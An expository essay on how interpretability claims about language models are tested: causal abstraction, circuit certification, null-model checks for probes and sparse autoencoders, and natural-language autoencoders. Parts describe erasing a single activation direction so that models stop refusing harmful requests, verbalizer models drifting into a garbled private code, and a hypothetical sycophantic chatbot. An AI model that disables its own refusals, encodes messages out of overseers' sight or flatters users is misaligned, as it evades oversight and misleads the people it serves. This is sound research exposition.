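An explanation gains more support if it predicts something that wasn't used to construct it. If the model finds the right name by detecting a repeated one, it should do worse when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tried passages like "Mary and John went to the shop. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The model scored "John" above "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent for the original sentences.

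The extra sentence might have confused the model for some other reason, so Wang and colleagues also tried passages in which that sentence repeated "John" instead. The model then made the mistake only 0.4 per cent of the time, which makes the result much more convincing. Still, they admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do with them. The prediction supports the claim that the model detects repeated names, but does little to show that these particular 26 heads are responsible.

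### Swapping an intermediate result

Researchers can test an explanation more precisely by replacing part of the network's computation with a value from another input. The explanation should then imply exactly which new answer the network will give. This is the basis of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if researchers can match its variables to parts of the network so that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

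Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes a + b, stores the result at a certain location, and then adds c. Researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3), and it outputs 6. They run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activation at the location, which should stand for 9. Then they run (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activation at that location with the recorded one. This swap is called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 9 + 3 = 12.

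An output of 12 would rule out several other hypotheses, but not all of them. If the location held b + c, the network would add 11 to 1 and also get 12. A second swap, with the activation from (4, 5, 9), separates the two:

| What the location holds | Output after inserting from (4, 5, 6) | Output after inserting from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
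| The final total | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

For this reason, Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs. If each number is a single digit, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps where the network gives the algorithm's answer ÷ all swaps tried.

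A swap counts as a success only if the network's output exactly matches the algorithm's. If the algorithm outputs 12 and the network outputs 11, the swap counts as a failure.

A score like this means little unless we know what a useless location would score. Geiger and colleagues (2023) use a task with two pairs of shapes, each a triangle, square or pentagon. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Suppose researchers believe that a location stores whether the first pair matches, but the location has no effect on the network's answer. A random pair matches a third of the time, so a swap should change the answer in four cases out of nine. In the other five, the answer should stay the same, and it would, so the useless location would score about 56 per cent.

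Geiger and colleagues' 2021 paper applied the method to two trained networks that judge how two sentences are related, for example whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A model based on BERT, an early Google language model, was right on 88 per cent of test cases, and an older kind of network was right on 46 per cent. Swaps showed that the BERT model partly followed the tree of logical steps that had generated the right answers, but revealed no such structure in the other network. This is some evidence that the BERT model did well because it had learned those steps, though a comparison of two networks can't establish that.

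### Networks with a known mechanism

Nobody can look up the right explanation of an ordinary network, so some researchers test their methods on networks whose mechanism they designed themselves. For the task with shapes, Geiger and colleagues set every weight by hand so that the network would follow the algorithm. They then ran each of the 81 possible inputs while replacing its result for one pair with that from a second input and its result for the other pair with that from a third. This gives 81³, or 531,441, combinations. The network and the algorithm gave the same output for all of them, and for the simpler swaps.

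They also trained a network of the same shape in the usual way. They saw no sign of the algorithm in its weights, but they could find a match for it by first rotating the activations, which means describing the same numbers along different axes. The more freedom researchers have to choose such a description, the easier it is to find a match, and some methods can find one even in random networks.

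Writing weights by hand works only for tiny networks. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses swaps during training. The training rewards the network for giving the output that a chosen algorithm would give after the same swap, so the network learns the mechanism along with the task. Other researchers have developed shared test beds, including InterpBench, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and Tracr, which turns a written program into a network's weights. A method that can't recover a planted mechanism is unlikely to find an unknown one, but a method that can may still fail on a network that learned its own, messier mechanism.

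*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) controls the task instead of the network. The models predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Four of the nine tasks need a single logical rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. The other five combine rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r". Names and irrelevant details vary, but the rules stay fixed, so Sheng and Fu know which simple skills each harder problem requires.

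Sheng and Fu compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from one in which training had forced 75 per cent of the weights to zero. When they used a fixed rule to pick the ten most important attention heads, the two models seemed to share many of them. But some heads had tied scores, and when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low, sometimes close to chance. Anyone who claims that two models "share a circuit" therefore has to say how they compared them.

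Another of their tests gave a clearer result. In one model, they removed the components that appeared in the circuits for combined rules but not in the circuits for single rules. Accuracy fell on combined-rule problems but stayed much the same on single-rule problems, as we would expect if those components help to combine the rules.

A famous circuit can also be a poor test of whether an AI agent can discover circuits, because an agent that gives the right heads for GPT-2 may have remembered them from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a reply in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit and cites published work on it, though it attributes the work to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research. Researchers therefore need to test agents on circuits that nobody has published.

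### How many swaps are enough?

Even a well-designed test uses only a sample of inputs, so a circuit may look better than it is by luck. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how much evidence a claim needs. Suppose the claim is that a certain set of attention heads carries the answer, in the sense that swapping their outputs changes the answer as predicted more than 90 per cent of the time. Let τ be this threshold and p the true success rate. Each swap provides on average

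D = p ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

units of evidence against the possibility that the true rate is only τ. A test that wrongly accepts a false claim at most 5 per cent of the time needs at least ln(20)/D swaps on average.

That comes to about 180 swaps if the true rate is 95 per cent and about 800 if it is 92.5 per cent. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of swaps. The practical tests that He and colleagues ran on small language models needed between 3.5 and 19 times the theoretical minimum.

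Researchers commonly use a simpler method, trying many candidate circuits on the same batch of prompts and reporting any that pass the threshold. He and colleagues checked this practice on GPT-2 small and five similar models, for which they had calculated the right answers exactly over 2,048 pairs of prompts. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice accepted it 38 per cent of the time with a batch of 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with a batch of 2,000. Their own test accepted no such claim in 3,600 attempts.

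They then audited seven larger models, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. Before each audit they registered the claim and predicted how many swaps it would take. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps. The number of swaps fell within the predicted range 89 per cent of the time.

It is much harder to show that no smaller circuit would do. Proving that two heads are not enough means ruling out every pair, whereas a single pair that works proves that two are enough. The models had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs, and ruling them all out took 100,000 to 300,000 swaps. He and colleagues did this for some models. In one family, three models all named capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, so their accuracy did not reveal that the middle-sized one needed exactly two heads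 to carry the answer while the other two needed exactly three.

These results are about as firm as any in the field, but the claims are modest. By this method, GPT-2 small needs three heads for the indirect-object task, while Wang and colleagues described 26. The counts differ because He and colleagues looked for the fewest heads whose swapped outputs change the answer at the last word, while Wang and colleagues looked for all the heads that help to produce that answer. In Hu and colleagues' terms, a certificate shows that the network uses these heads, but not which operation they perform. It also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test.

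He and colleagues applied the same method to refusals. In five models that refuse most harmful requests, they certified that removing a single direction, or pattern, from the activations prevents refusals for more than 90 per cent of such requests. After the removal, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent of 572 harmful requests, down from 65 to 91 per cent. Adding a pattern of this kind made them refuse nearly all harmless requests. This is strong evidence that refusal depends on the pattern, though the pattern might represent harm, refusal itself or something else that leads to refusal.

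### Proposals for auditing circuit claims

A test can be precise and still fail to support the conclusion researchers draw from it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, put this as "validation is not identification". Validation shows that the output changed as expected when researchers intervened. Identification means showing that the proposed mechanism, rather than another, explains the change. For patching, Lin and Liu say identification requires at least three assumptions: that the circuit includes every relevant path, that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant one, and that the score measures the right behaviour. The backup heads in GPT-2 show that the second assumption can fail.

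They want any paper that makes a causal claim to say so, explain how its evidence identifies the cause, list its assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were false. They examined ten papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Five treated a good test score as support for a causal claim without explaining why. A second survey of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where one would be unlikely to appear.

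The proposal is sensible, but the audit seems harsh on Wang and colleagues. Lin and Liu record the Wang paper as having no test that could have proved it wrong. But Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit was incomplete, found some, and reported this in their summary.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that a paper's own disclosures aren't enough, because problems often come to light after publication. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms, with each claim linked to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. Guidelines would develop from whatever proved useful there. Software such as *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, testing them and using them to alter models, may make some of this work routine. Its case studies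 compare circuit-based choices with conventional ones.

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and say guidelines should set only minimum requirements. One requirement they suggest is running every method on a null model, such as a network with random weights. If a method produces an equally convincing mechanism there, its success on the real network is no evidence that it has found a real mechanism.

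## Can false or conflicting explanations pass the same tests?

In 2009, a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. The standard analysis of the time indicated that activity in parts of the salmon's brain was related to the emotions in the photographs. It ran a separate test on each of thousands of small regions, without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred independent tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99 per cent.

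The salmon was a null model because it could not have been thinking about the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many methods for explaining AI fail the same kind of check, because they return plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In an early case from 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. For example, a map that mostly traces the outlines of objects would look sensible whatever the network was doing. Researchers have since run the same check on newer methods.

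### Probes on networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often compare a probe's accuracy with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing it with the accuracy of the same kind of probe on copies of the network with random weights. If k out of B random copies do at least as well as the real network, the test gives

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1),

and by the usual convention the result is significant if p is below 0.05. With 20 random copies, the real network has to beat all of them, which gives p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

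The paper applies this test to three kinds of published result, using 100 random copies each time. In the first, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still detect traces of words like "dreadful". When probes classified words by part of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the random copies.

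The third result held up better. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, an open language model. The numbers that represent the words before any layer processes them already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. After random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. So there is good evidence that training added information about places, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

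The probes on random networks correctly detected information that was there, but their success undermines the further belief that the network had learned to work it out. Comparing a trained network with random ones can therefore support a belief about what training added, but a probe that passes this comparison still doesn't show that the network uses the information.

### Readable features from random numbers

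People can name the features that sparse autoencoders produce, which makes these features seem harder to get by accident. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on random versions of the same models. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model read passages in which the feature was active and wrote a description. It then read passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether those words activated the feature.

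The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. The method can fail, since it scored near chance on a control that replaced every word of the input with fresh random numbers.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from language itself. Any particular word is rare, and a random network may preserve that pattern or even sharpen it. "Active on the word Tuesday" could then be a true description of a feature in a network that has learned nothing about days of the week. They also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and this did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Features were less tied to single words in the later layers of the trained networks, but not in those of the random networks. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained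 models. Other researchers had found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has one set of weights that determines when each feature is active and another that determines which pattern the feature adds to the reconstruction. They set one or the other at random and prevented it from changing, or from changing much, during training. These are the scores they report, each out of 1:

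| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the activations' variation it reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well a single feature identifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly features can be used to edit a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, a good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people in Paris speak French.

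The comparison is less damaging than the table suggests, because the closest matches mostly came from a version that was only loosely random. In that version, training could move each pattern until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. At that limit, the learned part of a pattern is 0.6 times as long as the whole, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the patterns were fixed, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. But completely random patterns did as well as trained ones at identifying concepts in at least one setting. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

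Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general, and say that if a new design clearly beat the random versions, there would be stronger evidence that it had found something real.

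### When the evidence fits several explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail. Estimation error comes from limited data, or from running many tests without a correction, as in the dead salmon study. A mismatch occurs when researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example when they find a concept with a probe and conclude that the network uses it. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly. The deepest problem, according to the paper, is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More data of the same kind would reduce estimation error, but the rival explanations would fit the new data too.

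To define identifiability precisely, the paper treats an explanation as something that predicts the answers to questions about a network. One question might be what the network will output if we set a certain activation to zero. Researchers choose the questions, the type of explanation they will allow, and a measure D of how far a prediction is from the truth. The error of an explanation e is then

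L(e) = the average of D(network's answer, e's answer) over the questions.

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed candidates has the lowest error. This depends on the question researchers ask and the candidates they allow, as well as on the network.

The paper attributes most failures to two conditions. The first is underspecification, where there is too little evidence to choose among the allowed explanations. It mainly affects saliency maps, probes and autoencoders. For example, researchers have altered images so that a network's saliency map changed greatly while its output stayed the same. The usual remedy is to allow fewer explanations. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects circuits, and the remedy is to ask more searching questions.

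A tiny network shows why the remedies differ. Its input X is 0 or 1, two units called A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either copy is enough to produce the right output, so three circuits pass a test of outputs: A alone, B alone, and both together. Allowing only the smallest circuits makes the problem worse, because it leaves a tie between A and B and excludes the circuit with both, which is the only complete account.

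Interventions rule out both explanations. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation "B alone" predicts 0 because it leaves A out. The same change to B rules out "A alone". Interchange accuracy measures the effect of this kind of swap, which makes it a better test than removing parts. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

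### All the explanations of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) took a network small enough to search and looked for every explanation of it that would pass the field's tests. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, and they trained it to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

There is more than one way to compute exclusive-or. A network could work out "A or B" and "A and B", then output 1 if "or" is true and "and" is false. Or it could work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then output 1 if either is true. The two methods always give the same output but have different intermediate values:

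| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues first listed every part of the network that could do the task on its own. They found 85 such circuits, all perfectly accurate. They then looked for every consistent way to read the units in each circuit as logical operations. Suppose a unit's activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four rows of the table. If researchers count anything above 0 as "true", the unit computes "or", but if they count only 2 as "true", it computes "and". The circuits had an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 in total.

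They also began with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where swapping activations had the effects each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange accuracy, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network. Even this stricter test therefore didn't show which algorithm the network used or where it was located.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between an algorithm and the network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had just one such match, and none had just one circuit reading. Training a network on more logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, up to about four tasks, perhaps because the network had fewer units to spare for each task.

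The 45,543 explanations don't necessarily all contradict one another. Two circuits may each be able to compute exclusive-or alone, as A and B could each copy the input. They conflict only when someone claims that one of them is how the network computes it. The task has only four basic inputs, with some noise added, so a language task would give false explanations many more chances to fail. But a language model also has far more parts in which to find a match. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They reasonably say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models has to show why.

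When several explanations pass the same tests, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. Someone who does this can still believe whatever those explanations have in common. For example, if every circuit that passes includes a certain unit, it is reasonable to believe that the unit matters, even if nobody can say what it computes.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

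Matching an algorithm to a network usually requires a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use linear mappings, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, they can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

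- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, the activation identifies the input. A complicated enough mapping can use that activation to work out what the algorithm's variables should be. After a swap, it can supply an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The algorithm then matches because of what the mapping computes. Sutter and colleagues argue that the first four conditions are realistic for modern networks, though some networks may break the second or third.

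The theorem guarantees that such a mapping exists but not that anyone could find it from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find some. On a numerical version of Geiger and colleagues' test with two pairs of shapes, they used a flexible mapping and reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy on small networks with random weights. They also tested Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Accuracy was almost perfect for models of every size with random weights, and high even for small trained models that had never learned the task. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task.

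The obvious reply is to allow only linear mappings. One Pythia model began to learn the indirect-object task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. The most complicated mapping was nearly perfect from the start, so its accuracy couldn't be used to tell what the model had learned. This suggests that linear mappings are the better test, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify that intuition formally. There is also strong evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, and a linear mapping could miss those. A successful linear mapping therefore supports only the conditional belief that if the network stores the variable linearly, it stores it in the place the mapping identifies.

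Testing a mapping on new cases also helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. An explanation that works on new names but not on a random network has passed two tests that the worst mappings fail. Some results need neither test because they involve no flexible mapping that could be adjusted. For example, He and colleagues swapped attention heads' whole outputs to certify how many heads carry an answer.

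### Patches that open a new path

Linear interventions can mislead too. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2023 for subspace patching, in which researchers copy only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction.

Suppose a network has one unit that responds to dogs but has no effect on the output, and another that could change the output but is 0 for every real image. Their activations are (0, 0) for a picture without a dog and (2, 0) for a picture with one. A researcher suspects that the diagonal direction (1, 1) represents dogs. The part of (2, 0) that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1), so patching it into the activations for the first picture changes them from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This activates the second unit, which changes the output. The researcher concludes that the network uses the diagonal to recognise dogs, but the patch only worked by activating a unit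 that is never active for real images.

This is an interpretability illusion, an explanation that looks valid but doesn't reflect the network's computation. According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and others who use such methods replied in part that the explanation still lets people predict and control the network. That reply supports the belief that patching along the diagonal will change the output, but not the belief that the network itself recognises dogs that way.

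Autoencoders rely on a different assumption, that their features are the network's own basic units. Lin and Liu cite a test of this by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one, and features from the larger one could often be broken down into combinations of other features. Both sets of features might still be useful, since descriptions at different levels of detail can both be accurate. But the number of concepts a researcher finds depends partly on the size of the autoencoder, so there is little reason to treat either set as the one the network uses.

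Lin and Liu want papers to state such assumptions openly. They surveyed 30 papers and found that none had a section for doing so. Between 19 and 26, depending on how strictly the rule was applied, used a test score to support a causal claim without separately saying why the score should count as support. On the strict count, this included all six papers on autoencoders but only two of the seven on patching, perhaps because researchers who use patching had already been warned about illusions. The coders often disagreed, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Stating an assumption turns an unsupported claim into a conditional one and lets other researchers see what to test, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

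### Choosing the better explanation

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the one that is simpler or explains more. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) want interpretability researchers to do the same. As a case where this is needed, they cite papers by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024), which gave apparently valid explanations of the same model on the same task but described mechanisms that were inconsistent with each other.

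Ayonrinde and Jaburi list features of explanations, which they call explanatory virtues, that they take to be signs of truth. One is fruitfulness, or success in predicting data that nobody used to construct the explanation. Another is unification, which means covering many observations with one account. They also value simplicity, and want explanations to be hard to vary, so that nobody can easily adjust them to fit an awkward result. They measure this with

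hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

where P(data | E) is the probability that the explanation E gives to the data and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase this score.

For example, suppose an explanation takes 100 bits to write down and the log probability of the data, also in bits, is −50. Its score is −150. A researcher then adds an exception to handle some difficult cases. If the exception takes 20 bits and improves the fit by only 5, the score falls to −165 and the explanation is worse. If it improves the fit by 30 bits instead, the score rises to −140 and the explanation is better.

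Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that how to measure complexity is still an open question in interpretability. Researchers usually prefer autoencoders that use few features at a time, but they could instead prefer those whose features take the fewest bits to describe, and the two standards can favour different explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In the network with units A and B, no rule that treats the two alike can choose between them.

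Simplicity may also be a poor sign of truth here, because networks often contain redundant parts, like the backup heads in GPT-2, and the simplest circuit that works may leave out much of what the network does. Fruitfulness seems a better guide, because we have no particular reason to expect a false explanation that fits the old data to predict new results correctly. But even an explanation with every virtue is only more likely to be true than the rivals that somebody thought of. Virtues can therefore justify preferring one account of a model's reasoning to another, but often can't justify believing it.

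### Doing without a single right explanation

Some researchers would give up the search for one right explanation. On this pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Physicists, for example, can describe moving bodies with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which, according to Méloux and colleagues, posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. A realist, who thinks a network follows one particular algorithm, may object that a useful explanation can still be false. The failures above don't refute the realist, since they concern the evidence and not the network. But as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, a realist needs identifiability even more than a pragmatist does, because only evidence that singles out one explanation could reveal the true algorithm.

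The pragmatic reply supports many of the beliefs that engineers need. If removing a pattern from a model's activations stops the model from refusing requests, an engineer can rely on that effect without knowing whether the pattern represents harm or refusal. But engineers still have to compare a feature's usefulness with that of a null model. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, features with completely random patterns scored about 0.6, so a successful edit alone doesn't show that a feature's meaning made it useful.

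On this reply, we can no longer justify believing that the model reached its conclusion in the stated way, and we can only partly justify believing that it will keep reasoning well. This hardly matters for exclusive-or, which has no new inputs on which the two algorithms could disagree, but a chatbot gets new inputs all the time. Suppose one explanation is that the chatbot gives the answer best supported by the evidence, and another is that it gives the answer the user seems to want. If all the test users wanted the truth, both explanations would predict its answers equally well, but they would predict very different answers for a user who hoped to hear that a dangerous treatment was safe.

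## What do we learn when one AI explains another's internal states?

A plain English account of a chatbot's activations while it answered would help show whether it was following the evidence or the user's wishes. Verbalizers are language models that write such accounts. Researchers training a verbalizer know which text a model was reading when they recorded an activation, but they don't know what the activation represents, so they have no correct description to check the verbalizer's against.

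Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this problem by testing whether a second model could recover the activation from the description alone. They call the pair of models a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently had the same idea, which *Cycle consistent activation oracles* compares to translating a sentence into another language and back. If the result is close to the original sentence, the translation presumably kept most of the information.

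### From activation to text and back

The researchers record an activation from a target model, whose weights stay fixed, as it processes a text. They take the activation at one position, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and pass it to the verbalizer, which began as a copy of the target model. They prompt the verbalizer for a description, replacing the numbers that would represent a placeholder word in the prompt with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.

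The reconstructor is another copy of the target model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description. A simple learned formula converts the reconstructor's activation at the last word into an estimate of the original activation.

If h is the original activation and ĥ is the estimate, training tries to reduce the reconstruction loss,

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

which is the average squared distance between the two. The reconstructor learns by correcting its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it tries out descriptions, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to accurate estimates.

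To see how good the estimates are, the researchers compare them with a crude strategy of always guessing the average activation, h̄. The fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

If guessing the average had a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructor had a loss of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor did no better than guessing the average.

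An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the matching activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which later training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. Claude was never shown the activations, so its summaries were guesses based on the text.

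The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style it had learned at the start. They also paraphrased the finished descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor was evidently relying on the ordinary meaning of the words, though the descriptions could still be false.

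### Changing the rhyme

There is good evidence that the descriptions contain real information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked a grader to work out facts about a text, such as its topic, from the descriptions alone, and the results improved during training. Some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on one set of questions rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that a language model could do well on these tests just by reading the original text.

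Their experiment with a rhyme is more impressive. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Descriptions of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers edited a description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, then added a multiple of the difference between the results to the model's real activation as it began the second line.

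With a strong enough push, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, the model behaved as before.

The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might only have made the model more likely to output that word. A second experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that didn't mention the expected output. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then edited descriptions to replace the reward for even numbers with a penalty. Adding the resulting difference made the model give odd numbers more often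 than adding a random pattern did. The effect depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

The researchers conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more cautiously that the experiment shows that the state influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. All three would respond to the edit in the same way.

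### Invented details

Much of what verbalizers write about the text is wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that one description in the rhyme experiment quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that contained nothing like it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA against the text. It confirmed about 64 per cent of claims about the text's theme, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually related to the subject. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a real collection that the text didn't mention.

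The researchers also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several adjacent tokens. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the repeated claims aren't independent. The same verbalizer generated them all from activations that the target model produced while processing almost the same text, so a systematic mistake could recur as easily as a true claim.

The error rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. There had been some reason to hope it would fall, because deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the pattern was too noisy to identify individual falsehoods.

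*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for smaller, open models. For the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic had released, the preceding text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of their claims. When Lek and colleagues trained three more NLAs by the same method, unsupported claims and badly written passages increased as reconstruction improved. Yet a model given only the NLAs' descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Lek and colleagues checked the claims only against the preceding text, so some of the unsupported ones may have accurately predicted what came next or described the model's processing.

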